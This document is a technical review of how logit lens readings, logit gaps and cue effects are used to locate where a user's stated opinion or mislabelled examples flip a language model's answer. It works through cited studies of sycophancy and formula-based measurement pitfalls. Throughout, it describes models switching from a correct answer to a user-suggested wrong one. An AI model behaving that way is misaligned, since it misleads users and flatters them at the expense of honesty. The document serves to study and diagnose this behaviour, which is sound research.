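# Logit lens analysis of bias amplification at the answer position in language models

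## How a prompt can bias an answer, and where in the model to look

Language models often switch from a correct answer to a wrong one when the prompt hints at the wrong one. The hint can work without carrying any evidence, as when a user mentions an opinion in passing or a worked example shows the wrong answer. Counting answers shows how often this happens, and logit lens analysis is used to look for where in the model it happens. The method decodes the activations after each layer as if they came from the final layer, which gives scores for the correct and hinted answers at every layer. At the token where the answer begins, the hinted answer often overtakes the correct one in the late layers. The last layers may be amplifying the bias, but the scores alone don't establish that.

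*Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the behaviour with a four-option question whose correct answer is (D) Helium. The model picks (D) when given only the question, but picks (B) Hydrogen when the user adds "I believe the answer is (B)". The added sentence is the cue, and (B) is the cued answer. The question without the cue is the plain prompt, and the question with the cue is the cued prompt. When the cue is a user's opinion, the behaviour is usually called sycophancy.

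### From prompt to answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the prompt into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta that much of this research uses, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP, which is a small feed-forward network. The attention heads move information between positions. At each token, a head computes its output from the vectors at that token and earlier ones. The MLP works on each position separately.

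Neither component replaces the vector at a position. Each adds its output to what is already there, so the vector is a running sum. Interpretability researchers call this sum the residual stream, and for this view of the model they usually cite Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Written out for one token position in a model with $L$ layers:

$$h^{(L)} = h^{(0)} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(a^{(\ell)} + m^{(\ell)}\right)$$

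Here $h^{(0)}$ is the vector the model starts with, $a^{(\ell)}$ is the combined output of the attention heads in layer $\ell$, and $m^{(\ell)}$ is the output of that layer's MLP. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) points out that the residual stream is also the only channel that carries information between components in different layers and at different positions. If a cue near the start of the prompt affects an answer at the end, some attention head has moved information from the cue's position toward the answer's.

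After the last layer the model normalises the vector, which means roughly that it rescales it to a standard size. It then multiplies the result by a matrix, the unembedding, which holds one direction $w_i$ for every token $i$ in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, its logit, and the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$z_i = w_i \cdot \mathrm{norm}\left(h^{(L)}\right), \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

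*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) covers each step in more detail. The relative probability of two answers depends only on the difference between their logits. B is more probable than D when $(w_B - w_D)\cdot \mathrm{norm}(h^{(L)})$ is above zero, and a difference of 2 makes B about 7.4 times as probable as D. The logit lens simply applies these last steps at an earlier layer, which is possible because the sum after layer 12 has the same shape as the sum after layer 32.

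### The answer position

The model produces a final vector at every token of the prompt, but it predicts the first token of the answer from only one of them. The answer position is the position of that vector, which in the simplest case is the last token of the prompt. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token has access to the entire prompt. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) gives this as the reason for looking there.

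Where the answer begins depends on how the prompt ends. Chen and colleagues end both versions of each question with the start of a reply, "I believe the answer is (", so that the next token has to be an option letter. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, instead append an instruction to reply with a single letter and no reasoning. They take the logits for the letters A to P at the final prompt token and, for each letter, sum the probabilities of the tokens with and without a leading space.

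When a model writes out its reasoning first, in a chain of thought, the answer position is no longer in the prompt. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, asked for replies that end "Therefore, the best answer is: (X)". The letter follows a long stretch of the model's own text, in which the model may already have argued for the cued answer. The plain and cued prompts also lead to different reasoning, so the two runs no longer match token for token. In a pilot with chain of thought, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues found that the internal signal of the bias was much weaker and pointed in a largely unrelated direction. Findings about immediate answers may therefore not apply to models that reason first.

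Even with immediate answers, the letter with the highest logit may not be the answer the model would write. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) compared the two in *Many Biases, One Circuit*. For five instruction-tuned models and a set of training checkpoints between 7 and 13 billion parameters, the two agreed on 94% to 100% of prompts. Agreement on plain text was lower for base models, which have had no assistant training, mostly between 60% and 93%. It was 56% on 40 items for the base version of Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, which often began its answer with a newline. When that happens, the last prompt token is not where the answer starts, so a reading taken there doesn't describe the answer.

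### Kinds of cue

Most of the cues in this literature come from Chua and colleagues' test suite. It covers nine kinds of bias, of which five matter most here.

| Cue | What goes into the prompt | Cued answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stated opinion | The user writes "I think the answer is (B) but I'm curious to hear what you think" | The option the user names |
| Fake earlier answer | The model's side of the chat already contains a wrong answer, and the user asks for the reasoning | The option in that reply |
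| Distractor fact | An irrelevant remark about a wrong option, such as the letter its text begins with | The option the remark mentions |
| Wrongly labelled example | The same question appears earlier, among solved examples, with a wrong label | The wrong label |
| Contentless pushback | After a correct first answer the user writes "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" | None |

The suite also has subtler patterns. In one, a black square marks the correct option in every solved example but a wrong option in the final question.

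A model that defers to a stated opinion may be behaving sensibly, since people who offer an answer are often right. Chua and colleagues guard against this explanation in several of their cues. The prompt with the wrong label tells the model to ignore incorrect labels, and the one with the distractor fact warns that the fact may be irrelevant. *Many Biases, One Circuit* uses a harsher test, in which the user admits to complete ignorance of the subject, adds "I'm almost certainly wrong", and suggests an answer anyway. The instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2b chose that option on 71% of 80 items, against 14% without a cue, which is hard to explain as deference to evidence.

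A second worry is that a cue naming (B) adds another letter B to the prompt, and the score of B might rise only because the model is copying a recent token. To test this, Chen and colleagues wrote opinions that describe the cued answer without using any of its words, such as "the lightest and most abundant element" for hydrogen. These opinions also flip answers, so shared wording cannot be the whole explanation.

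Pushback with no content fits this scheme poorly because it doesn't point to a particular option. Chua and colleagues count any change from a correct first answer. Chen and colleagues compare the token just before the first answer with the token just before the second in the same conversation, whereas other cues require two separate prompts. With this kind of pushback, a layer-by-layer reading can compare the correct answer only with whichever answer the model finally chooses.

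### Paired prompts and flips

The basic unit of evidence is a pair of prompts that differ only in the cue. Call the correct option $c$, the cued option $t$, and the model's answers on the two prompts $a_{\text{plain}}$ and $a_{\text{cued}}$. In the definition of Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, the pair is a flip if

$$a_{\text{plain}} = c \quad\text{and}\quad a_{\text{cued}} = t$$

and the model has resisted the cue if both answers equal $c$. They drop pairs in which the cue happens to point to the truth, and pairs in which the model gets the plain prompt wrong. A model that moves from D to A under a cue for B has changed its answer, but this is neither a flip nor resistance.

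The plain prompt provides a baseline, because models also make mistakes without a cue. When Chua and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, a now outdated OpenAI model, it picked the cued option on 35.5% of questions when the prompt stated an opinion. It picked the same wrong option on 12.5% of plain prompts, so the cue accounts for only the difference of 23 percentage points. Chua and colleagues subtract the baseline, while the definition of a flip excludes questions the model could not answer correctly without the cue.

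The prompt pairs also need checking. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta and colleagues found that in 24% of their stated-opinion items, the plain and cued prompts were identical after their software loaded them. They excluded those items from their rates. Including them would have made the cue look weaker than it is.

An answer letter can also change for reasons other than bias. Chen and colleagues add a third version of each question, which contains no opinion and swaps the labels of Helium and Hydrogen while leaving the option text in place. The correct answer is now (B). Comparing this version with the cued one helps to separate how the model handles an opinion from how it finds the right letter.

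Selection affects every curve that researchers draw from flips. Chen and colleagues started from 2,476 questions and kept only those where the model answered correctly, followed every swap of labels or option texts, and switched to the suggested answer for at least one wrong opinion. For each question, they then used the wrong option that moved the model most. Such a sample suits the study of a mechanism but doesn't represent the average question well. Because researchers select flips by their final answer, the cued answer must lead at the last layer of the cued run, so only the depth and shape of the path to that lead can be findings.

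The second is that a flip is all or nothing. A cue can raise the probability of B from 5% to 45%, but if D is still the most likely answer, no flip is counted. *Many Biases, One Circuit* therefore also reports how much the cue raises the probability of the cued option. Layer-by-layer readings also use continuous scores, so they can detect a shift toward the cued option even when the answer doesn't change.

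### Probes, steering, ablation and patching

This report also refers to four other techniques, including linear probes and steering vectors. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts something from a model's activations, such as whether the model will change its answer. If the probe succeeds, the information is present at that point in the model, though the model may not use it. A steering vector is a fixed direction that a researcher adds to or subtracts from the residual stream while the model runs, to see whether the answer changes.

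Gupta and colleagues, in the alignment-tuning paper, use the same direction to predict the bias and to reduce it. They average the activations at the answer position over flips, subtract the average over resisted pairs, and scale the result to length one. As a probe, this direction separates flips from resisted pairs best at 55% to 74% of the way through the network, depending on the model. Subtracting it during the run restores the correct answer on 7% to 20% of flips, compared with under 5% for a random direction. Most flips remain, so a direction can predict the bias well without accounting for most of it.

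Head ablation removes the contribution of one or a few attention heads and checks what changes in the output. Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the model on both prompts, copies an activation from the plain run into the same place in the cued run, and checks whether the original answer returns. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tried this on Gemma 2 2B with suggested answers to multiple-choice questions. The model avoided sycophancy 49% of the time without patching, 65% with a patch at layer 20 alone, and 86% with plain-prompt activations at every layer and every prompt token. The full patch's success is unsurprising because it nearly deletes the cue. Narrow patches are more useful for locating the cue's influence, since a patch at one layer or one head can work only if the influence passes through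 that layer or head.

### The question of depth

When a cue in the prompt flips the model's answer, the cued answer ranks highest by the last layer. At which layer does it first rank highest, and does a layer-by-layer reading show how this happens?

Suppose the score of (B) stays level with that of (D) for half the network and then climbs. Three accounts fit this curve. The first is that the bias only becomes visible late. The user's opinion may have reached the answer position much earlier, in a form that does not yet point along the unembedding direction of B, and Chen and colleagues stress that the lens cannot detect information in such a form. A stronger claim is that the bias grows late, meaning that later layers add to the cue's effect on the gap between the scores of B and D. The strongest is that the bias grows back, meaning that the cue's effect had shrunk, or training or an intervention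 had reduced it, and later layers restored it. To show growth, a researcher has to compare the cued run with the plain one at the same layers, since the winning answer may climb late in an unbiased run as well. To show regrowth, the researcher has to measure a fall in the cue's effect before the rise.

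## How the logit lens turns a layer into answer scores

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in a 2020 post about GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The largest GPT-2 converts a final vector of 1,600 numbers into scores for 50,257 tokens, and nostalgebraist applied the same conversion to the vectors after earlier layers. The first layers gave nonsense or crude guesses at the next token, the middle layers often gave reasonable guesses, and the later layers refined them. The blogger chose the word "lens" because the method shows only part of what the vectors contain.

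In one example from the post, the prompt used the word "plasma" in a sentence, then repeated the sentence's wording up to the point where "plasma" should come again. GPT-2 predicted the word correctly, but the lens ranked it low until the last few layers. Attention heads may have copied the word to the final position late, or they may have brought it there earlier in a form the lens couldn't read. The curve would look the same either way. The curve for a letter that the user suggests can be ambiguous for the same reason.

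The design of a transformer does not guarantee that the logit lens works. A model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute the same outputs, and the lens would then produce meaningless scores. But each layer adds to the existing sum, so a model can easily keep using the same directions from one layer to the next.

### From one vector to four scores

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, applied the lens to sycophancy at the answer position. With $h_\ell$ for the vector there after layer $\ell$ and $W_U$ for the unembedding, their formula is:

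$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U \cdot \mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)\right)$$

Take the helium question again, where D is correct and the user suggests B, and a reading after layer 18 of a 32-layer model. The researcher runs the model on the whole prompt as usual and saves $h_{18}$ at the answer position. The saved vector then goes through the model's final normalisation. In Llama models this is RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its root mean square and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain $\gamma$. For a vector with $d$ coordinates, and leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero:

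$$\mathrm{Norm}(h) = \gamma \odot \frac{h}{\mathrm{rms}(h)}, \qquad \mathrm{rms}(h) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} h_i^2}$$

GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the coordinates and adds a learned offset.

Multiplying the result by $W_U$ gives the logits. Only the four option letters matter here, and the logit gap compares two of them:

$$g_\ell = z_B - z_D = (w_B - w_D)\cdot \mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)$$

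A gap of −0.5 at layer 18 means that the lens makes B about 0.61 times as probable as D.

This reading leaves out layers 19 to 32. It gives the answer the model would produce if those layers added nothing, which never happens in normal use. At layer 32 no layers remain, so the reading must match the model's real output. Rana (2026) checked for this match on every prompt in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, a study of why the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct uses words that the prompt forbids. The first version of that paper had applied the final normalisation twice at the last layer. Such an error distorts only the end of the curve and can look like a sudden rise or fall, so it matters a great deal for claims about late layers.

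### Choices that change the reading

Each layer also has its own normalisations, which prepare the vector for that layer's attention heads and MLP. *TriLens* (2026), a method for detecting made-up answers, uses only the model's final normalisation for the lens, as Wang and Rana do. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026), a study of why models miscount letters in words, instead applies the normalisation of the layer being read. The learned gains differ between layers, so with this method a gap can change from one layer to the next even if the vector does not. Researchers can also leave out normalisation by accident. In TransformerLens, a widely used interpretability library, the *ActivationCache* function that collects vectors for a lens reading skips the final normalisation unless the user switches it on.

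The formula assumes that the model normalises only the copy of the vector that a component reads, not the running sum. Most current language models work this way. In the older post-norm design, the model normalises the sum after every attention and MLP block, so going straight to the final normalisation skips steps the vector would normally go through. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of a chess-playing network with this design, had to adapt the lens for that reason.

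Researchers can also take readings at different points within a layer. Datta and colleagues took two per layer, one before the attention heads and one before the MLP, to attribute a jump to one or the other. A related technique scores the output of a single attention or MLP block instead of the running sum. *TriLens* normalises each output separately, so a tiny output and a huge one get the same scores if they point in the same direction. Rana divided every output by the root mean square of the final vector, so the contributions add up to the final logit and show how much each block added to a token's score.

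The lens scores single tokens, but many answers are longer. Rana used the first token of each forbidden word and found similar results when repeating the main analyses on the 1,071 of 2,500 prompts where the word's preferred spelling was a single token. Comparing first tokens fails when two options share the same first token, because the gap between their scores is then zero at every layer.

Option letters avoid that problem, but a letter with a space in front of it is a different token from the letter alone. In Llama 3.1 the two versions of D are tokens 35 and 423, as *Mind the Gap* (2025) points out, and each has its own unembedding direction. The paper tested 15 models with both versions. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, Llama-3.1-8B answered 61.5% of questions correctly when the prompt ended with the space and the model supplied only the letter, and 63.9% when the model supplied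 both as one token. On another test, the same change raised Qwen 2.5 72B's accuracy by more than 11 percentage points.

The safest token to score with the lens is the one that would naturally come next. After "Answer:" that is usually the letter with a leading space, and after an opening bracket it is the bare letter. To cover both tokens, a researcher has to add their probabilities, as Gupta and colleagues do at the output, not their logits. If the two logits are $z_1$ and $z_2$, the combined logit is $\log(e^{z_1}+e^{z_2})$.

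### Reducing the scores to a curve

Four logits at 32 layers under two prompts make 256 numbers for a single question, so every study needs a summary measure. The logit gap is the most direct. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged, so a rise in B's logit may not make B more likely, but shared shifts cancel out in the gap. For the same reason, TransformerLens' *HookedTransformer* has a setting that removes the shared part from the unembedding.

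The gap also equals the difference between the two log probabilities, because the softmax divides both tokens by the same total. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) uses this form at the model's output, taking the log probability of the answer that matches the user's opinion minus the log probability of the honest answer. It presents every question in both answer orders to counterbalance a 93% bias toward option A in the Gemma model it tests. Subtracting the plain prompt's gap also helps correct for this bias, as long as the cue doesn't change it.

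Probabilities are easier to interpret than logits, but they compress changes near 0 and 1. In a two-way choice between B and D, raising B's logit minus D's from 0 to 2 raises the probability of B from 0.50 to 0.88. Raising the difference from 4 to 6 raises the probability only from 0.982 to 0.998. Datta and colleagues therefore used a logit difference to follow the evidence for the correct answer, and a probability gap to measure how much probability had shifted from it to the wrong answer.

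Some studies apply the softmax only to the listed options, which keeps unrelated tokens from affecting the comparison. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) does this with the model's output to measure how much a suggestion changes it. At an early layer, though, the restricted softmax can show a strong preference among options that all have very low probabilities. If B has a probability of 0.0004 over the full vocabulary, D has 0.0001, and the other letters have practically none, the restricted softmax gives B 80%, even though a model decoding from that layer would almost never produce either letter.

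Wang and colleagues summarise their lens readings with a "decision score", which places each option between the lowest and highest logit at that layer:

$$DS(x) = \frac{z_x - z_{\min}}{z_{\max} - z_{\min} + \epsilon}$$

The constant $\epsilon$ is tiny and only prevents division by zero. The lowest option always gets 0 and the highest gets 1, however far apart they are. Two very different sets of logits can therefore get identical scores:

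| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits, nearly tied | 2.00 | 2.01 | 2.02 | 2.03 |
| Probabilities | 0.246 | 0.249 | 0.251 | 0.254 |
| Logits, far apart | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Probabilities | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| Decision score in both cases | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |

The difference between two options' decision scores can grow while the gap between their logits shrinks. Suppose B has a logit of 3, D has 0, and the other two options have −10. The decision scores of B and D are then 1 and 0.77. If B's logit falls to 2 at a later layer and the other two options rise to −1, the scores become 1 and 0.33. B's lead over D in decision score has grown from 0.23 to 0.67, while its lead in logits has fallen from 3 to 2. The decision score can show which option leads, but a widening distance between two options' scores is weak evidence that a bias is growing.

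Wang and colleagues also compare the plain and cued prompts with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_v P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

Here $P$ and $Q$ are the lens readings of the two prompts at the same layer, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. KL divergence picks up any change, including changes unrelated to the options, and doesn't show which option gained. If the plain prompt gives B and D 0.5 each, a cue that moves B to 0.9 and a cue that moves B to 0.1 both give a divergence of 0.51. A spike in the late layers therefore shows that the cue changes the readings there, but not that it favours the cued answer.

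The simplest measures use only the order of the tokens. nostalgebraist plotted the rank of the model's eventual prediction at every layer. *Not Just RLHF* (2026) defines an "onset layer" as the first layer where the wrong answer's probability exceeds the correct answer's, which is also where the logit gap first rises above zero. In its example, this is layer 17. A gap that rises from −0.1 to 0.1 has the same onset layer as one that rises from −5 to 5 at the same point, and the gap can fall below zero again in later layers.

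### Late visibility, late growth and re-amplification

Subtracting the plain prompt's gap from the cued prompt's gap at the same layer gives the cue effect:

$$e_\ell = g_\ell^{\text{cued}} - g_\ell^{\text{plain}}$$

The following numbers are invented.

| Layer | Plain gap | Cued gap | Cue effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 18 | −0.5 | +0.5 | 1 |
| 26 | −2 | +1 | 3 |
| 32 | −4 | +3 | 7 |

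The cue effect shows late growth, rising by 4 between layers 26 and 32. The cued gap rises by only 2 over these layers, but on the plain prompt the gap moves 2 further toward the correct answer. A cue's effect can therefore grow partly because the cue prevents a gain that the correct answer would otherwise have made. By the last layer, the probability of B in a two-way choice with D is 0.02 on the plain prompt and 0.95 on the cued one.

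If the cued gaps were instead 0, 1, 2 and 3 and the plain gaps were −5, −4, −3 and −2, B would pull steadily ahead in the plot of the cued run. The question would still count as a flip, since D wins on the plain prompt and B on the cued one. But the cue effect would be 5 at every layer. The later layers would raise B relative to D by the same amount on both prompts, and the cue's entire effect would have arisen before layer 10.

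A cue effect of 0, 0.8, 0.2 and 1.5 at the same four layers is re-amplification, because the effect falls by three quarters before it grows again. If a researcher subtracts a steering vector at layer 18 and the effect drops from 1 to 0.2, a later rise to 1.5 would also count. The researcher then has to measure the effect just after the intervention, because the final value could be the same if the intervention had barely worked.

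Existing summaries can miss this pattern. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) looks for a mid-layer peak that later fades. At each layer, it averages the log-odds of the model's answer over trials where the model disagreed with the user's wrong claim, and subtracts the average over trials where the model gave in. Its "peak excess" is how far the highest difference exceeds the final one, as a percentage of the final one. This formula gives 0% for the series 0, 0.8, 0.2, 1.5, because the highest value is also the last. The measure also compares trials with different outcomes, whereas the cue effect compares the same question with and without the cue.

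Averaging over questions can also hide a fall. Suppose the cue effect at four layers is 0, 2, 0, 2 on one question and 0, 0, 2, 2 on another. The average is 0, 1, 1, 2, which never falls, even though the effect on the first question disappeared and came back. Reading only four layers can also miss a dip, so supporting a claim about regrowth requires readings at every layer and a curve for each question.

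Late visibility is harder to rule out, because it can produce the same cue effects as late growth. Suppose that by layer 10 the cue has added a component of size 3 to the vector at the answer position, at right angles to $w_B - w_D$. The gap between the scores for B and D doesn't change, so the lens shows a cue effect of zero. If layer 26 then copies the component into the direction that separates B from D, the measured cue effect jumps, even though the cue had added the full component at least 16 layers earlier.

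Chen and colleagues found a difference in depth of this kind using activation patching. Swapping vectors between the plain and cued runs began to shift the answer around layer 12, but with the lens they located the retrieval of the answer at layer 17. The information behind the biased answer was therefore at the answer position about five layers before they could read the answer there with the lens.

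Other lenses are designed to reveal such information at earlier layers. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) uses a tuned lens, which adds a learned correction for each layer. A Jacobian lens estimates how the remaining layers would transform the vector on average.

### Growth without any new bias

The lens divides by the size of the whole vector, so a cue effect can also grow when no layer writes anything that favours the cued answer. For example, a residual stream might have only two coordinates, with RMSNorm and gains of 1. The cue has put 1 into the first coordinate, which is the bias component, and everything else in the vector amounts to 10 in the second. The root mean square of $(1, 10)$ is 7.11, so RMSNorm scales the bias component down to 0.14. Later layers then cut the other content from 10 to 2 and leave the bias component alone. The root mean square of $(1, 2)$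 is 1.58, so the bias component is now 0.63 after RMSNorm.

If the unembedding difference $w_B - w_D$ is $(5, 0)$, the logit gap rises from 0.70 to 3.16, and the probability of B in a two-way choice with D rises from 0.67 to 0.96. On a plain prompt with 0 in the first coordinate, the gap stays at 0 throughout, so the cue effect also grows more than fourfold.

If the network ends with $(1, 2)$, the model's output really does change, favouring B by 0.96 to 0.04. But the late layers produced this change by removing unrelated content, and they might do the same on a prompt without a cue. The change therefore gives no reason to look in those layers for a component that detects the user's opinion and promotes it.

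The two sources of growth can be separated. Let $u$ be the unembedding difference with the gains included, $s_\ell$ the root mean square of $h_\ell$, and $\delta$ what the next layer adds to the vector. Then:

$$g_{\ell+1} - g_\ell = \underbrace{\frac{u\cdot\delta}{s_{\ell+1}}}_{\text{newly written}} + \underbrace{u\cdot h_\ell\left(\frac{1}{s_{\ell+1}} - \frac{1}{s_\ell}\right)}_{\text{rescaled}}$$

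In the example, $\delta = (0, -8)$, so $u\cdot\delta = 0$. The first term is therefore zero, and the whole increase of 2.46 comes from rescaling.

Real models contain components that work through the normalisation in this way. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes a neuron in the last layer of GPT2-medium that has almost no direct effect on the logits. Activating it makes the vector much larger, so the normalisation shrinks everything else and the output becomes less certain. The paper also describes a neuron that makes the vector smaller and the output more certain. That neuron would enlarge an existing lead for B without adding any information about B.

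Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, tested the mechanism in GPT-2 Small. They fixed one last-layer neuron at a time to its average activation and measured how much the model's loss changed, then repeated the measurement with the normalisation's scale frozen. Freezing the scale removed a substantial part of the effect for six confidence-regulating neurons, and most of it in some cases, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. The confidence-regulating neurons write almost entirely into a few directions that the unembedding barely reads. Stolfo and colleagues also found such neurons in several other models, including Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports directions that the unembedding barely reads but that change how certain the output is, apparently through RMSNorm.

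Across whole networks, however, rescaling usually makes late growth in bias look smaller. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) found that vectors grow as they pass through the layers, with extreme growth in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. The blog post *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* reports average growth of about 4.5% per layer in GPT2-XL. At that rate, the vector becomes 2.9 times as long over 24 layers, and a bias component of constant size shrinks to about a third of its earlier value in the lens reading. When the vector grows like this, a cue effect that stays steady in the lens reading means that later layers are adding to the bias.

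Dividing by a positive number can't change which option leads, so under RMSNorm, rescaling alone can't move the onset layer or a token's rank. It doesn't affect the decision score either, because that score doesn't depend on the overall size of the logits. In the table of invented gaps, though, the plain and cued gaps keep their signs from layer 18 onward, so rescaling could in principle account for the entire rise in the cue effect from 1 to 7. That would require the plain run's vector to shrink to an eighth of its size and the cued run's to a sixth, which is unlikely in a model whose vectors normally grow. Readers can't rule it out from the gaps alone, so a study that claims late growth should also report the size of the vectors.

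Another remedy is to use the same scale for every layer. *Diversity of Transformer Layers* (2025) writes the final logits as a sum of contributions from each layer, all multiplied by the scale from the final normalisation. Rana's scores for attention and MLP outputs work the same way. In the two-coordinate example, dividing both vectors by the final value of 1.58 gives a gap of 3.16 at both layers, so the apparent growth disappears.

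## Layer-by-layer readings when the prompt suggests a wrong answer

### Wrongly labelled examples

Researchers studied models' layer-by-layer predictions on misleading prompts before they turned to user opinions. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave models up to 40 solved classification examples followed by a new item. The baseline was a prompt with correctly labeled examples, rather than one with no examples. In the other version, the researchers rotated the labels, so that in a sorting task every plant might carry the label "sport" and every sport the label "animal". The rotation stayed the same throughout a prompt, so the model had a consistent pattern to copy.

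The study tested 11 models on 14 datasets. For GPT-J, a 2021 model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, accuracy after 40 examples was 0.28 lower with rotated labels than with correct ones, and 0.12 lower when only half the labels were wrong. On tasks with more than two labels, GPT-J increasingly chose the rotated label over other wrong ones, so it was copying the pattern and not just making random errors.

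Halawi and colleagues measured the accuracy of the lens reading at each layer instead of a logit gap. In a two-label task, they counted an item as correct if the right label's probability was above its median across the dataset, which corrects for a model's general preference for one label. Because accuracy only counts correct items, it stays the same if a layer merely widens one label's lead over the other.

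Accuracy developed similarly through the early layers whether the examples had correct or rotated labels. The curves then separated at what Halawi and colleagues call a critical layer, where the difference in accuracy first reaches half of its final value. In GPT-J this happened between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. It happened at layer 9 in Pythia-6.9B and between layers 13 and 17 in Llama-2-7B. After that, accuracy tended to rise with correct labels and fall with rotated ones. The wording of the prompt also mattered. On a dataset of film reviews, accuracy with rotated labels rose and then fell for 10 of 15 prompt formats, while four showed no such pattern.

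With rotated labels, GPT-J therefore gave better answers when the researchers switched off its later layers:

| Version of GPT-J | Accuracy, rotated labels | Accuracy, correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| No layers after 16 | 47.7% | 64.0% |
| No attention heads after 16 | 47.6% | 64.5% |
| No MLPs after 16 | 38.0% | 65.8% |

Switching off the late heads recovers almost as much as switching off entire layers, while switching off the late MLPs does very little. Since heads are the components that move information between positions, the wrong labels probably still influence the answer position after layer 16. If so, their effect grows in the late layers and doesn't just become visible there. But GPT-J is the clearest case. In GPT-NeoX-20B, a larger model, switching off the late layers raised accuracy with rotated labels only from 45.2% to 46.1%, and switching off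 the late heads alone didn't raise it at all.

Halawi and colleagues also identified some of the heads responsible. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier passage resembling the current one and copies what came next. The "false induction heads" attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the new item and raise the scores of those labels. The researchers scored every head in GPT-J on a toy sorting task and ablated the top five. This shrank the accuracy gap between correct and rotated labels by 38.9% on average across the 14 datasets, so these heads explain only part of the gap. Accuracy on prompts with correct labels fell by about 1.3 percentage points. When the researchers applied the lens to the heads' own outputs, they found that the five heads raised the rotated label's logit by an average of 6.5 more than the correct label's, compared with −0.04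 for randomly chosen heads.

The early part of the curves is harder to interpret because the lens assigns little probability to any of the task's labels there, so similar accuracy doesn't show that the model is treating the two kinds of prompts alike. An appendix plots the total probability on the labels, and the difference between the prompts emerges as this total rises. Some of the accuracy loss in late layers also isn't caused by wrong labels, since stopping at the critical layer improved accuracy on most datasets even with correct examples.

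### A user's opinion

Wang and colleagues took the same approach to opinions. They put a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B" before MMLU questions, always naming a randomly chosen wrong option. They tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and OLMoE, along with OPT-6.7B, Pythia-6.9B and Falcon-7B. The models' answers matched the opinion 63.7% of the time on average, with a range from 46.6% to 95.1%. This figure includes questions that the model would have got wrong anyway, so it doesn't measure how often the opinion changed the answer. A model guessing at random would match the opinion a quarter of the time.

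Wang and colleagues computed a 0-to-1 decision score for each answer option at each layer of Llama and Qwen. In layers 1 to 10 of Llama, the correct and suggested options had similar scores, whether or not the prompt included an opinion favoring the wrong answer. The scores separated around layers 16 to 19, where the correct option scored higher without the opinion and the suggested option scored higher with it. The researchers place the point where the opinion starts to dominate near layer 19 of 32 in Llama and at layer 22 of 28 in Qwen.

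On cued prompts, the correct option never gains a strong lead at any layer, so these curves don't show the model favouring the correct answer and then abandoning it. Wang and colleagues note this and conclude that the opinion prevents the model from forming a preference for the correct answer. Elsewhere, though, they call the same result an "override" of learned knowledge, which suggests that the model had first settled on the correct answer.

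When the examples in the prompt were misleading, GPT-J's middle layers gave better answers than the full model, so stopping early recovered some correct answers. Stopping early would not help if an opinion in the prompt keeps the correct answer from forming at all. Average scores can't fully settle whether this happens, because the correct option could lead in early layers on some questions without the lead showing up in the average.

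Wang and colleagues also argue that sycophancy emerges in two stages, because the KL divergence between the plain and cued readings rises only after the decision scores have separated. A single shift could produce the same delay, because the decision score compares the four letters however improbable they are, while KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary. Suppose that at layer 19 the lens gives B a probability of 0.0008 and D 0.0002 on the cued prompt, and the reverse on the plain prompt, while each other token has the same probability on both. The divergence is about 0.0008. If a later layer makes both letters a thousand times more probable on each prompt, the divergence rises to about 0.83, even though the preference between B and D is no stronger.

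The paper also gives conflicting layers for the peak divergence in Llama. The discussion of the curve puts it around layer 23, while the section on patching puts it at layer 32. A later comparison of first-person and third-person opinions describes the divergence as negligible until about layer 24 and highest in the final layer, which fits a peak at 32 but not at 23.

Wang and colleagues used the location of this peak to choose which layers to patch, layer 32 in Llama and layer 27 in Qwen. When they copied the plain run's state into the cued run, Llama's agreement with the user dropped by 36%. Copying in the other direction raised its agreement on plain prompts to 47%. They take this as confirmation that late-layer representations cause sycophancy.

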